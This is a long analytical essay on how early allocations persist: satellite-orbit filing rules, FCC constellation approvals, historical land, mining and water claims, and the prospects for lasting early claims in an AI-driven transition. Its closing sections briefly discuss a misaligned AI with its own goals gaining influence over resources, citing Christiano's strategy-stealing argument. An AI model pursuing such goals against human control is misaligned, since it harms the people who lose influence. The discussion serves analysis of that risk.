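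In 1997 ITU members introduced a due-diligence rule that requires a government to name the satellite's manufacturer and the launch company, and to give the contract and delivery dates. The members also shortened the time limit, which had been up to nine years with extensions. The ITU later began charging for processing filings, but it did not require a deposit that a government would forfeit if nobody launched the satellite.

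The changes didn't end the problem. *Equitable Access To Space* (Oberst, 2002) refers to the ITU's "obvious failure" to keep up with the flood of paper satellites. An ITU conference paper (2015) describes governments filing for the same frequencies every one to three degrees along parts of the orbit. Each filing could leave later applicants uncertain for up to seven years, because no rule required a government to withdraw its filing early if it abandoned the project.

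As Oliar and Stern warned of early awards in general, the right may go to somebody who never builds anything.

### Milestones for constellations

The operator of a large low-orbit system, called a constellation, could secure frequencies for thousands of satellites by launching just one within seven years. In 2019 ITU members added three milestones for constellations in the main commercial satellite bands. Operators must now launch 10 per cent of the constellation within two years after that seven-year period ends, half within five years and all within seven.

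For a constellation of 10,000 satellites filed in January 2026, the deadlines would be:

| Deadline | Satellites required | If the operator falls short |
|---|---|---|
| January 2033 | 1 | the filing lapses |
| January 2035 | 1,000 | it may keep 10 times the number launched |
| January 2038 | 5,000 | it may keep twice the number launched |
| January 2040 | 10,000 | it may keep only the number launched |

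An operator with 600 satellites in January 2035 would keep the right to 6,000. If it had 2,000 three years later, its limit would fall to 4,000.

This is much milder than the work rules of the California gold camps and does little to discourage inflated filings. A company that wants 1,000 satellites can file for 10,000, launch 1,000 by 2035 and stop. In 2040 it will still have the 1,000 it wanted, and in the meantime later applicants will have had to plan around a much larger system.

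### The filings of 2025 and 2026

In the last week of December 2025, China filed for about 203,000 satellites in 14 constellations, according to Chinascope's *China Submits Record 203,000 Satellite Applications to ITU*. Two of these, CTC-1 and CTC-2, have 96,714 satellites each, and a newly registered national research institute applied for both. Rwanda had filed for more than 300,000 satellites in 2021, although CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, called China's the largest constellation filings on record.

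*The 200,000-Satellite Filing* (Grey, 2026) argues that the scale of the filings shows they are not a plan for near-term launches. A Chinese defence of the filings, in Alta Grove's *China with recent ITU filings for 200,000 satellites calls for greater transparency*, describes them as a routine step that operators must complete two to seven years before launch. Both can be true, since the rules require early filing and also reward countries for using it to claim more than they need.

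The milestones will help show whether China intends to build both constellations, but not soon. If the deadlines for both run from December 2025, China needs one satellite in each by the end of 2032 and more than 19,000 in total by the end of 2034. That total is more than the number of satellites operating today.

The ITU doesn't decide whether a constellation is a good idea. The Bureau checks that filings follow the rules, and it has a backlog. At their 2026 conference in Doha, members gave it more money and better tools, according to HeadTopics' *Satelliten-Boom* (2026). National regulators decide what their own companies may launch. In the United States this is the FCC, which had several large requests from American companies this year:

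| System | Satellites | FCC decision |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX, more second-generation Starlink | 7,500 | approved in January |
| SpaceX, direct service to phones | 15,000 | approved by early October |
| SpaceX, Starmind data centres | up to 1,000,000 | approved with conditions on 25 November |
| Blue Origin, Sunrise data centres | up to 51,600 | still pending in late November |

In January the FCC put off a decision on the rest of the Starlink satellites SpaceX wanted. SatNews (2026), a trade news site, reported the phone approval. StartupCafe's *SpaceX primește aprobarea autorităților din SUA* gives the figure for Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's space company.

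### A million satellites for computing

SpaceX applied to the FCC on 30 January 2026 for Starmind, a group of satellites that would run AI computing in orbit on nearly constant solar power. The application drew more than 1,500 public comments, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX Receives Government Approval to Launch Space Data Centers* (2026). Amazon, the satellite operator Viasat and the American Astronomical Society asked the FCC to refuse it. Amazon, which is building a rival to Starlink, said that SpaceX would need centuries to launch all the satellites.

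The FCC rejected these petitions. It treated environmental concerns and the effect on optical astronomy as outside its remit, StartupCafe reports. To reduce the risk of debris, SpaceX promised to test satellites at lower altitudes before raising them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites* (2026). The FCC accepted SpaceX's debris plan only for satellites below 600 kilometres, and the company must submit a final plan before launching any higher.

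The deadlines follow the same intervals as the ITU's. According to International Business Times UK's *Donald Trump's FCC Clears Elon Musk's Million-Satellite Plan Despite Concerns Over Collisions* (2026), SpaceX needs one working satellite by November 2033, 100,000 by 2035, 500,000 by 2038 and the full million by 2040. Starlink has just over 11,000 satellites, and between 2035 and 2038 SpaceX would have to add about 365 a day, not counting replacements.

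Formally, SpaceX loses the authorisation if it misses a deadline, but Amazon's experience suggests that the FCC may be more lenient. Amazon had to launch half of its 3,232 broadband satellites by 30 July 2026, but in June it had only 331. The FCC waived that deadline (Broadband Breakfast, *FCC Grants Amazon Leo Deadline Waiver*, 2026) but kept the final one in July 2029.

The FCC did penalise Amazon for missing the deadline. Satellites launched after that date lose their priority until half the constellation is working or 15 to 20 months have passed, whichever is later. Until then, Amazon must reach agreements with existing operators before using them. SpaceX wanted the loss of priority to be permanent, but the FCC refused. A regulator can more credibly threaten to remove priority than to revoke the whole licence, because removing priority doesn't shut down a service it wants.

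Starmind would use lasers for most of its communications and radio mainly as a backup. The ITU does not manage laser light, and no international body assigns low orbits. If SpaceX fills a band of altitudes with satellites, later operators will have to work around them, regardless of who has priority in the frequency register. For such a system, launching early could therefore matter more than filing early with the ITU.

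### Proposals for the 2027 conference

ITU members will revise the rules at a conference in Shanghai from 18 October to 12 November 2027. About 80 per cent of the agenda concerns satellites and other services provided from above the ground, according to Broadband Breakfast's *ITU Secretary-General* (2026).

African countries proposed one item, which concerns frequencies between 37.5 and 51.4 gigahertz. The bands under discussion total 10 gigahertz, over 60 times as much as the FCC will sell in its next C-band auction, although rain weakens signals at such high frequencies. African countries fear that early filers will take the best of this spectrum too.

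The Uganda Communications Commission (2026) describes four options:

- Method A would leave the rules alone.
- Method B would give preference to countries with no geostationary satellite registered in these bands and at most one filing in progress. It might also give them eight years instead of seven to launch.
- Method C would create separate rules for geostationary satellites and constellations, with measures to help developing countries.
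- Method D would give preference to eligible countries for both kinds of system, let some of them have more time, and offer technical help. It also includes possible measures against hoarding.

In December 2025 the United States supported Method A and African countries supported Method C, according to *Equitable access to FSS in Q/V bands* (Mchunu, 2025). China and, to some extent, European regulators supported Method B. Several Balkan countries wanted to exempt one geostationary system per country from the seven-year limit.

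Methods B, C and D would leave existing systems and filings alone. This makes agreement easier but gives governments a reason to file before the rules change.

Supporters of first come, first served say it has led to efficient use of the geostationary orbit and that nobody has offered a workable replacement. The idle reservations from the 1970s and 1980s partly support their case. A position held for a country that can't afford a satellite provides no service, and it may obstruct another operator.

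Critics answer that the queue favors countries that already have money and engineers. Poorer countries may struggle to launch within seven years, and they have less bargaining power in coordination talks. The paper satellites also weaken the efficiency argument, because the queue produced thousands of claims to frequencies that nobody was using.

A preference that expires if the country doesn't launch would avoid the worst faults of both systems. Established operators would lose little in bands that are not yet full. But foreign companies might look for eligible countries to file for them, much as a mining company obtained reserved seabed through Nauru. The country could earn fees for filing, as Tonga did, without gaining a satellite service of its own.

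The conference has no formal agenda item on dividing low orbits fairly. At the 2023 conference, members only invited governments to contribute to studies of the question, according to Transfinite's *WRC 2027 Agenda Item Details*. A draft from the APT, a group of Asia-Pacific governments, calls for both studies and stricter rules on constellations.

American companies want to change a different rule, the international power limits that have protected geostationary satellites from interference by low-orbit systems since the 1990s. In April 2026 the FCC relaxed the limits within the United States, and Amazon says this could increase its network's capacity by 700 per cent. Broadband Breakfast's *U.S. Should Prioritize Satellite Spectrum Sharing at WRC, Groups Say* (2026) reports that the FCC's space adviser and two think tanks want the same change worldwide. Brazil will probably object because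 it has invested heavily in a national geostationary system. China might agree because it is launching its own large constellations.

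## Why some early allocations lasted and others did not

Imperial's water right, which dates from 1901, still protects its farms when the Colorado River runs low, but the landlords of Prince Edward Island and Bengal no longer hold their estates. The table compares the seven cases, with the colonial grants in two rows.

| Case | Rule of assignment | Conditions | Left out | What persisted | What ended or changed it |
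|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English enclosure | Grandfathering | Pay for fences and a share of the costs | People who used the common only by custom | Distribution: a few owners held most of the land | No later law reversed the awards |
| Prince Edward Island | Grant, with a lottery for location | Bring settlers, pay quitrents | The Mi'kmaq; tenants | Rule, for 108 years | Compulsory purchase in 1875 |
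| British India | Grant to tax collectors | Pay the land tax | Peasants who worked the land | Rule, for about 160 years | Abolition in the 1950s |
| American land | First possession; lotteries in Georgia | Five years' residence for homesteaders, none in Georgia | Native nations; Black people in Georgia | Plot sizes for over a century; winners' wealth for at least 18 years | Sale, inheritance, slow trade between neighbours |
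| American mining | First possession | Work the claim; now mostly an annual fee | Native Californians, many Chinese miners | Rule, since the 1850s | Congress stopped selling the land in 1994 |
| Western water | First possession | Keep using the water | Tribes, for decades | Rule, since the 1850s | Negotiated cuts and payments soften it |
| Radio spectrum | First possession, then grandfathering | Serve the public interest | Latecomers, many educational stations | Priority for established stations | Auctions for new licences, buybacks from 2016 |
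| Satellite orbits | First to file, with some reserved places | Launch within seven years | Countries that could not afford satellites | Rule, since at least the 1970s | Milestones from 2019 |

Most rows of the table show allocation rules lasting, partly because this is the easiest kind of persistence to observe. The best test of whether holders kept their advantage is Georgia's 1832 land lottery, where the winners stayed richer but their children did not.

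### What kept early claims in place

Secure legal title explains much of why some early allocations lasted. It protected Prince Edward Island's proprietors even though they broke their promises, and it prevented any later royalty from applying to Barrick's gold. Libecap (2018), in *Property Rights to Frontier Land and Minerals*, adds that property rights give their holders political influence and social standing as well as wealth, so holding a title can help someone defend it.

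American radio stations kept their places on the air without owning their frequencies, because the commission nearly always renewed their licences. Creek allottees had valid titles but often lost their land after Congress removed the restrictions on sale and outsiders took them to court. A claim seems to be safe when officials and judges habitually honour it. They usually do so when the claimant has title, but in these two cases title was neither necessary nor sufficient.

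Difficulty in trading did more to preserve the pattern of ownership than to preserve anyone's fortune. Georgia's farms kept the surveyors' plot sizes for decades because a farmer could expand only by breaking up his neighbour's plot. Bleakley and Ferrie call this delayed adjustment, as distinct from path dependence, in which the starting point would matter forever. They compare it to the problem with television channels, where one station that refuses to move can block a whole band.

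The FCC's incentive auction avoided that problem by treating each station as entitled to a channel, but not necessarily its existing one, so the FCC could move stations that refused to sell. England's enclosure commissioners had similarly replaced each farmer's scattered strips with a block of land. Unlike Georgia, both cases had an outside body that could rearrange everyone's holdings at once, and it did in a few years what private bargaining might have taken generations to do.

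A right is also harder to remove once people have invested in using it. Colorado's farmers had dug their ditches relying on their priority dates. Satellite companies had launched satellites to use the C-band, so the FCC made the new users pay the companies' moving costs. In a much older example from *Persistence* (Voth 2020), a survey of research on long-run effects, Roman towns in France survived the fall of the empire and stayed where the Romans had put them, even where the site no longer suited trade. Roman towns in Britain collapsed, and the towns that grew up later were more often on the coast or on navigable rivers.

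Still, some claims lasted with almost no investment behind them, such as Prince Edward Island's empty lots and the orbital reservations that many countries have never used. Investment may affect the terms on which a claim ends more than how long it lasts, since others can see what the holder spent and feel obliged to repay it.

The remaining mechanism is political. A 5 per cent royalty would have cost Barrick $500 million, which is about $5 for each of roughly 100 million American households, so Barrick had far more reason to lobby against the royalty than any household had to lobby for it. Established radio stations had a similar advantage in 1927, because the people who might have opened stations on new frequencies did not yet have businesses to defend.

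On Prince Edward Island the losers were easier to organise. Each tenant paid rent every year to a landlord he could name, and tenants and their allies could win elections. They won in 1838 but gained nothing, because the British government, which they could not vote for, could overrule them. In India, too, abolition came only after independence. Even when losers were organised, they seem to have needed a government that answered to them in order to succeed.

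### The transitional gains trap

Suppose a city limits the number of taxis and gives Adams a licence for free. The limit lets him earn 5 a year more than he could in an open market. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, that extra income is worth 100, so he sells the licence to Baker for 100. Baker now earns the extra 5 a year, but he could have earned the same by putting his 100 in the bank.

If the city now abolishes the limit, Baker loses 100 and Adams keeps his 100. *The Transitional Gains Trap* (Tullock, 1975) uses this reasoning to explain why many programmes that appear to favour an industry leave the people in it no better off than anyone else. The gain went to whoever was there at the start. *The transitional gains trap* (Carden and Moore, 2025) applies the same reasoning to explain why people fight for privileges that bring them only an ordinary return.

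The limit may still be wasteful. Suppose Baker's licence makes passengers pay an extra 5 a year in fares and give up journeys worth 1 a year to them. Their loss of 6 a year is worth 120, so they could pay Baker 100 to give up the licence and still be 20 better off. But they would pay twice, first in high fares and then in compensation, while Adams would pay nothing. Prince Edward Island's tenants were in much the same position in 1875, when they bought their farms after a lifetime of paying rent.

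How much compensation Baker deserves depends on what he expected. If buyers think there is a 2 per cent chance each year that the city will abolish the limit, they will want a return of 7 per cent instead of 5, and will pay only about 71 for the licence. Baker has then already received extra income for bearing that risk, so compensation of 100 would pay him for it twice.

Politicians can also threaten to take a privilege like this away. Holcombe (2019), in *Transitional gains and rent extraction*, notes that Tullock thought governments created such gains by mistake. Holcombe combines Tullock's trap with Fred McChesney's theory that politicians collect payments by threatening to take rents away. Baker is an obvious target because he has 100 to lose.

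New York's taxi licences, called medallions, are the standard example. According to the Manhattan Institute, their price rose by more than 2,700 per cent between 1975 and 2013, and one sold for $1.26 million. Kay (2004), in *Nobody wins when there are too few taxis*, thought the harm from such licensing was usually irreversible. He was probably right about the politics, but companies such as Uber then began carrying passengers without medallions. Fares fell to about what they would have been without the limit on medallions, according to The Troy Messenger's *The unintended consequences of Uber*. Medallion prices collapsed, and whoever owned them at the time bore the loss.

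### What ended early advantages

Technical change destroyed the medallion's value while the law behind it remained in force. It can also make a claim more valuable, as drilling did for some Oklahoma homesteads and mobile phones did for television channels. The value of an early claim therefore depends partly on future technology, and later uses of the resource may be worth more than the original one.

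A family that sells an asset gives up control of it but keeps the gain. Georgia's winners, for example, could sell their land at once and keep its value. Inheritance shrinks a fortune more, because heirs divide it. If winners had divided the average gain of $748 equally among their children, and those children had done the same in equally large families, each grandchild would have received about $26. English landed families avoided this by leaving most of an estate to the eldest son.

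Taxation could have taken much of the gain in Bengal. If the tax in the earlier example had doubled along with the landlord's rents, he would have kept 20 rupees instead of 120. The Permanent Settlement ruled out such an increase in advance. None of the seven cases includes a clear example of a tax that took most of an early claimant's economic rent, and the royalties proposed for American mining never passed.

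Conditions requiring use ended many claims when somebody had both the power and a reason to enforce them, as rival miners did in the gold camps. Enforcement was much harder once the holder had full title or powerful friends, as Governor Patterson found on Prince Edward Island. The threat to EchoStar's licences worked, but EchoStar still received the market price for them.

Compulsory purchase ended the claims that had survived every other challenge, and how much the holders lost depended on the price. Prince Edward Island's earlier commissioners had proposed paying twenty years' rent, but three East Asian governments paid far less after 1945.

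### Land reform in Japan, Taiwan and South Korea

In all three countries, tenants farmed a large share of the land in 1945 and often gave about half the crop to a landlord. Within eight years most of them owned their farms.

| | Japan | Taiwan | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main law | 1946 | 1953 | 1949, amended 1950 |
| What landlords could keep | About 1 hectare of rented-out land if they lived locally, more in Hokkaido | About 3 hectares of average rice land | Up to about 3 hectares, if they farmed it themselves |
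| Price | Fixed in yen at 1945 values | 2.5 times the yearly main crop | 1.5 times the yearly main crop |
| Share of farmland under tenancy, before and after | 46% to about 10% | About 40% to about 16% | About 65% to about 8% |

The terms were hard on landlords. Taiwan had already capped rents at 37.5 per cent of the main crop in 1949, so compensation of 2.5 crops equalled less than seven years' rent. In South Korea, compensation of 1.5 crops equalled about three years' rent where the landlord had taken half the crop. Japan's price was nominally more generous, but inflation destroyed most of its value before many landlords could spend the money. War, inflation and late payment did similar damage to the value of the bonds South Korea gave its landlords.

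Taiwan protected its landlords better. It paid them 70 per cent of the land's price in bonds denominated in rice or sweet potatoes and 30 per cent in shares of state companies. Tenants paid for the land over ten years at 4 per cent interest. Their annual payments came to about 31 per cent of a year's crop, less than their previous rent.

Few governments have been able to do this. Japan was under American occupation, so its landlords could not block the reform in the legislature as they had blocked stronger measures before the war. Taiwan's government had just fled mainland China, and its leaders owned little land on the island. In Korea the Japanese owners had gone home, the American military government had sold many of their farms to tenants in 1948, and North Korea had already given land to its peasants for free. Many South Korean landlords expected the law and sold privately before it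 took effect.

Fear of communism gave all three governments a reason to act quickly. They also had detailed land records, which Japan had compiled at home and in its colonies. The East India Company had no such records in Bengal in 1793.

The reforms then became first allocations themselves. Japan passed a law in 1952 that restricted farm size and leasing to stop landlords from coming back. The law also made it hard for good farmers to expand, and Japanese farms stayed small for decades after many owners had taken jobs in town.

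Losing the land did not necessarily end a family's advantage. China's Communists confiscated land without paying for it, which was much harsher than anything in Taiwan or Japan. Yet Voth cites research in which Alberto Alesina and colleagues found that descendants of the pre-revolutionary elite still have more education and higher earnings than the average Chinese person. Families may pass on habits and ambitions even after losing their land, which would also fit the results from Georgia.

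### Neighbouring places and false precision

Much of the evidence on lasting effects comes from comparing places, and neighbouring places tend to resemble each other. If two neighbouring landlord districts are both poor, that may be one piece of evidence instead of two, in which case a statistical test that counts it as two will overstate how certain the result is.

In 2019 the economic historian Morgan Kelly argued in *The Standard Errors of Persistence* that this problem affected many of the best-known studies. Conley and Kelly (2024), in a later paper with the same title, illustrate it with simulations of 250 imaginary towns. Each town has a historical value and a modern value that are unrelated, but nearby towns have similar values of both. A test that ignores this resemblance finds a significant link in 38 per cent of the simulations, when it should find one in about 5 per cent. The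 250 towns provide about as much information for estimating an average as 12 independent ones would.

Conley and Kelly then reran one leading regression from each of 30 published studies. They allowed for broad geographical trends and grouped the data into a few large regions, so that neighbours no longer counted as independent. Most of the original results had been significant at the 0.1 per cent level, but only two of the 30 remained significant even at the 5 per cent level.

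Dell's study of the mita, a forced labour system in Peru, was among the studies whose results were no longer statistically significant when Conley and Kelly retested them with a new method. Under that method, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one Dell found about 19 per cent of the time, compared with 0.1 per cent in her original regression. Her argument also rests on evidence that Conley and Kelly did not examine, including records from before the mita and the history of roads and estates.

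Voth had replied to the 2019 paper, objecting that Kelly had tested the first and simplest regression in each study, before the researchers added controls for region and location. In a study of Protestantism and literacy in Prussia, random noise did better than the real variable 56 per cent of the time in the simple regression but only 1 per cent of the time in the full one. Voth also thought the usual correction for resemblance between neighbours was good enough.

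The objection about simple regressions is weaker against the 2024 paper, which used regressions with the full set of controls. The usual correction now also looks less reliable. Müller and Watson (2024), in *Spatial Unit Roots and Spurious Regression*, showed that it can fail when the resemblance between nearby places is very strong, and a guide to their methods co-written by Voth says the same (Becker, Boll and Voth 2025, *Spatial Unit Roots in Regressions*). The correction requires the researcher to choose a distance beyond which places count as unrelated. *Bandwidth Selection for Spatial HAC Standard Errors* (2026) finds that choosing a distance that is too short or too long makes results look more certain than they are.

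None of this proves that the past had no effect. Conley and Kelly's method usually leaves only four or five independent groups, so an effect has to be large and consistent to pass, and they stress that a failed test may only mean the data are too weak. I would be much less confident in the exact size of any effect estimated from a map, and somewhat less confident that the effect exists.

Some of the seven cases are more exposed than others to the problem that neighbouring places resemble each other. Banerjee and Iyer's comparison of Indian districts is the most obvious worry, and its coding of the Central Provinces is also disputed. The enclosure estimates may be vulnerable too, because their measure of Parliament's leniency varied very gradually across the country. Georgia's wealth results are much safer, because a draw from a drum decided who won. Resemblance between neighbours also would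 not explain why Georgia's farms were exactly 490 acres on one side of a line and 250 on the other.

### Cases that people remember because they lasted

Suppose that 20 of 100 early allocations lasted a century and the other 80 soon disappeared. If historians write about 15 of the survivors and only 5 of the others, a reader will find that three quarters of the known cases lasted, when only one fifth of all the allocations did.

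Something like this probably affects the published research. Voth points out that very few papers report finding no lasting effect. For instance, the reasons researchers give for the survival of antisemitism might also lead us to expect that places that persecuted witches treat women worse today. He knew of no paper that showed this, and suspects that the link could not be proven. Chance also produces false positives. If a researcher tests 20 historical variables against 10 modern outcomes, about ten of the 200 regressions will look significant at the 5% level even if the variables and outcomes are unrelated.

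The table has the same weakness, since its cases are famous partly because their rules survived or took a long struggle to end. Sutter and Marshall's claim to California's gold lasted only a few months, and people remember it because of the rush that ended it. Many other short-lived claims must have left no record. So although the seven cases can show how an early advantage lasts, we can't use them to estimate how often one does.

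Evidence is more reliable when researchers start with everyone who took part, whatever happened to them later. The studies of Georgia's eligible men, Prince Edward Island's 67 lots and the 52 mining codes come close to doing this.

Nearly all the cases also come from Britain, its colonies or the United States, where courts usually protected the titles of legally recognised owners. Revolutions in Russia and China cancelled such titles without compensation, and including them would make legal title look much less secure.

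## Whether early claims would last longer in an AI-driven transition

A homesteader's 160 acres did not wear out, but AI chips lose value quickly. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, cites research that puts the loss at 30 per cent a year. At that rate a chip keeps about a sixth of its value after five years and 3 per cent after ten. Some of what companies are now competing for will therefore give them only a short advantage. The claims that might outlast those in the seven cases are mostly on things nobody can reach yet, such as asteroids and other stars.

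### Grid connections, chips and shares

Data centres use so much electricity that a connection to the grid has become a scarce resource. Before a grid operator connects a new power plant or a very large customer, it studies whether the lines can carry the extra power. Most American operators used to study proposed power plants in the order developers applied. Developers applied early for projects they might never build, much as governments did with paper satellites. By the end of 2022, more than 2,000 gigawatts of projects were waiting to connect.

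In July 2023 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates transmission between states, replaced this system with a "first-ready, first-served" rule. Operators now study applications in groups. Developers must pay deposits and show that they control a site, and they may face penalties if they withdraw. This discourages speculative filing, but it also shifts the advantage from the earliest applicants to developers who already have land and money.

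The federal rule covers power plants, not data centres. Texas, which runs most of its own grid, has had a similar rush of requests from large users of power. By late 2025 they had asked its grid operator, ERCOT, for more than 200 gigawatts, over twice the grid's record demand. A state law passed that year requires them to pay at least $100,000 for a study and disclose similar requests elsewhere in Texas. It also gives earlier users a kind of seniority, as in western water law, by requiring only large users that connect after 2025 to let ERCOT cut their power in an emergency.

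A good grid connection could stay valuable for decades, but new power lines would make it less scarce. Few factories can make the most advanced chips, and governments restrict their export, so an early buyer may be ahead for a few years. To stay ahead longer, the buyer has to use the chips to obtain something that lasts.

Shares in AI companies might be such a thing. Many of these companies have grown while private, when only founders, employees and large investors could own them. Trammell and Patel report that private firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent. Selling shares to the public would spread ownership only to a limited extent, because the richest 1 per cent of households own 54 per cent of publicly traded shares and the poorer half own 1 per cent.

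Early shareholders may still do worse than they hope. Trammell and Patel point out that the developers of a new technology have usually captured only a small part of its value. Most of the growth that railways made possible went to people who bought and sold goods, not to the railways' owners.

### Who could own an asteroid

Nobody yet mines asteroids or sells solar power from space, and settling another star system would take technology that doesn't exist. The potential gains are enormous, since the Earth receives only about one two-billionth of the Sun's output.

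The Outer Space Treaty bans national claims but does not clearly settle whether a company may keep what it digs out of an asteroid. In 2015 the United States passed a law that lets its citizens sell resources they extract in space. It also promotes the Artemis Accords, which state that extraction is not the kind of national claim the treaty forbids. By mid-2026, 67 countries had signed the accords, while China was promoting a rival framework for the Moon. Marcuzzi and Terzi (2026) note in *Outsourcing the final frontier* that the treaty has no means of enforcement and that no international body has jurisdiction over commercial disputes in space.

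In the American view, a company can own the metal it removes but not the asteroid. As in an open fishery, this gives each company a reason to work fast. The first to arrive could also cover the best ground with equipment and so keep it without owning it. Sunlight doesn't run out, but a company could keep others out of the most convenient orbits by filling them with solar panels.

Marcuzzi and Terzi compare today's space companies with the East India Companies, to which European states gave trading monopolies from the seventeenth century. SpaceX's share of the mass launched into orbit worldwide rose from less than 10 per cent in 2014 to almost 80 per cent in 2025. Reusable rockets are economical only if they fly often, and outside customers did not need enough launches. So SpaceX created its own demand with Starlink, which accounted for 72 per cent of its launches in 2025. Frequent launches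 lowered its costs, so it could launch more satellites, and rivals found it harder to catch up.

SpaceX resembles England's East India Company more in how governments treat it than in its powers. The East India Company's 1600 charter let it make treaties, govern territory and wage war, which SpaceX has no power to do. But a state that relies on one company to compete with rival states hesitates to restrain it, and Marcuzzi and Terzi find that reform of the old chartered companies tended to come only after expensive crises.

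A state can also take back what it gave. Parliament ended the Company's monopoly on trade with India in 1813 and with China in 1833, and the Crown took over its territories after the revolt of 1857. SpaceX could lose its share of launches more easily than a company could lose a charter, because a rival with a cheaper rocket could win those launches without any change in the law. Satellites already in the best orbits would be harder to displace, though.

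### How a short lead could become a lasting one

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought, an institute that studies the transition to advanced AI, think that AI able to replace human researchers could bring a century of technological progress in a decade (*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, 2025). MacAskill puts the chance of such rapid progress starting within ten years at more than one in three, according to Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*.

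Courts and legislatures would not speed up nearly as much as technology. If technology moved ten times faster, the seven years that the ITU allows for launching a satellite would cover 70 years of progress at the old rate. Whoever was ahead could claim a great deal before the rules changed.

MacAskill and Moorhouse list several ways to do this without a war. A leading country or company could buy minerals and sites for power plants before others saw their value. It could also build solar farms on the high seas or in space, file huge numbers of patents, or use its influence to shape regulation. They compare this with Russia, which used better military technology to expand from the sixteenth century onwards and still draws much of its power from that land. But Russia's hold on the land lasted far longer than the rulers who acquired it, since the tsars lost everything in 1917 and the state that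 replaced them kept Siberia.

A lead is especially valuable if growth keeps accelerating. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of an economy whose output at time *t* is e^(*t*²). A leader one period ahead has an output of e^((*t*+1)²), which is e^(2*t*+1) times as large, and this ratio grows over time. Under ordinary exponential growth, with output of e^*t*, the leader's output is always e (about 2.72) times as large.

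| Time | Follower, accelerating | Leader, accelerating | Ratio | Ratio under ordinary growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 55 | 20 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 55 | 8,103 | 148 | 2.7 |

Both economies follow the same path, and the follower is never more than one period behind. The ratio rises because the leader is always at a faster stage of growth.

The same example shows why a large ratio may not last. Suppose growth stops when an economy reaches 8,103. The leader reaches that limit at time 2, when it has 148 times as much as the follower. The follower reaches it one period later, and the ratio falls to 1. The leader keeps its advantage only if it has used that period to take something the follower needs, such as land, energy or military control. The example also leaves out the possibility that the follower may catch up sooner by copying the leader's technology.

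MacAskill and Moorhouse think a leader could also take other star systems, by sending probes carrying machines able to build an industry from local materials. They calculate that accelerating ten billion one-kilogram probes to 99 per cent of the speed of light would need less than a minute of the Sun's output. This is a theoretical minimum that excludes the energy needed to slow the probes on arrival.

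They also suggest that star systems may be "defence-dominant", meaning much easier to defend than to attack, in which case the first to settle one could keep it indefinitely. MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) considers how different allocation rules would work under those conditions. Giving each system to whoever reached it first would let the groups that were most powerful at the time keep their power, and a government auction would do the same for the richest bidders. Owners might trade some systems later, but the final division would still depend heavily on the initial one.

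Unlike a homesteader, the owner of a star system would be safe from later conquest or forced sale, but only if defence is easier than attack. There is little evidence that it would be. Forethought acknowledges that castles and trenches also favoured defenders until somebody found a way past them.

In a talk in July 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith said he was surprised by how often people tell him they are confident that defence would win in space. He doesn't share their confidence. One reader of the talk guessed that the chance was about 80 per cent, but nobody has any experience of such a war.

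### Keeping the same share forever

Suppose people control 99 per cent of the world's resources and an AI with its own goals controls the other 1 per cent. Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) explains why people might keep about 99 per cent in the long run. Imagine dividing the people into 99 groups, each with the same resources as the AI. If every group can gain influence as effectively as the AI can, the 99 groups and the AI should all end up with equal shares.

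For this to work, each group needs a strategy as good as the AI's. Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, thinks people could "steal" (copy) the AI's strategy if they had equally capable AI systems that did what they wanted. For example, if the AI makes money by investing well, a group of people can have its own AI invest in the same way and keep the proceeds.

Christiano's reasoning about people and AI also applies among people. Some people are better than others at holding on to wealth, which may explain why the poorest of Georgia's lottery winners kept no lasting gain. These differences would matter much less if everyone had equally good AI advisers, because few people would gain or lose share through the quality of their decisions. A family that started with a thousandth of the world's resources would tend to keep a thousandth, so the starting distribution would almost entirely determine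 later ones.

Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail. The most important is that people may not manage to build AI that does what they want. People may also save less than the AI does. If the AI devotes all of its 1 per cent to gaining future influence while people devote only a tenth of their 99 per cent, the amounts are 1 and 9.9, and the AI ends up with about 9 per cent of the influence. A minority could also threaten to destroy the world unless given half of it, a threat the majority could not copy. Christiano concludes that the assumption isn't strictly true but is close enough to be a useful starting point.

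Carlsmith is less comfortable with it. He imagines beings with "locust-like" values, who want only to expand and consume as fast as possible. They might burn most of a galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner. Anyone who wanted the galaxy for something else could not copy this strategy without destroying what they wanted. More generally, people who stop to think, or who refuse to lie and steal, may lose ground to those who don't.

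Carlsmith distinguishes this from the losses from ordinary racing, which an agreement could reduce because everyone would prefer to go slower. Locusts would never agree because they don't want to slow down. Somebody would have to stop them from arising or growing, and Carlsmith is frightened by how much control this might require.

Early claims would therefore be less secure if Carlsmith is right than if Christiano is. Latecomers would gain little from this, because the shares that early claimants lost would go to whoever was most ruthless.

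### When owners no longer need workers

A farm with ten tractors and two drivers gains little from an eleventh tractor but would pay well for a third driver. This is why accumulating capital has usually raised wages and lowered the return on capital. Trammell and Patel think it is also why the economist Thomas Piketty was wrong about the past when he argued in 2013 that wealth tends to become ever more concentrated unless wars or taxes interrupt it.

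They think Piketty could be right about the future. If robots can drive the tractors, an eleventh tractor is as useful as the tenth, and almost all income eventually goes to the owners of capital. People without capital could no longer catch up by working. Poor countries would also lose their main way of catching up, combining their workers with imported machines.

Suppose one family has ten times as much capital as another. If both reinvest everything and earn 10 per cent a year, the ratio stays at ten to one. If the richer family earns 12 per cent because it has access to better investments, the ratio reaches about 25 to one after 50 years. Trammell and Patel expect such differences in returns to persist. They conclude that almost everything would eventually belong to those who were richest at the transition, or their heirs, especially those who saved the most.

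Their main remedy is a steeply progressive tax on capital, with especially high rates on large inheritances. They accept that it would slow growth. It would also need international agreement, because owners could move their investments. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries, one of them raises its tax, and the investor puts all new earnings into the other. The other country will have twice as much of the capital after around a decade if returns are 5 per cent a year, and within a year if they are 100 per cent. Some capital might also move to the high seas or into space, outside any country's control.

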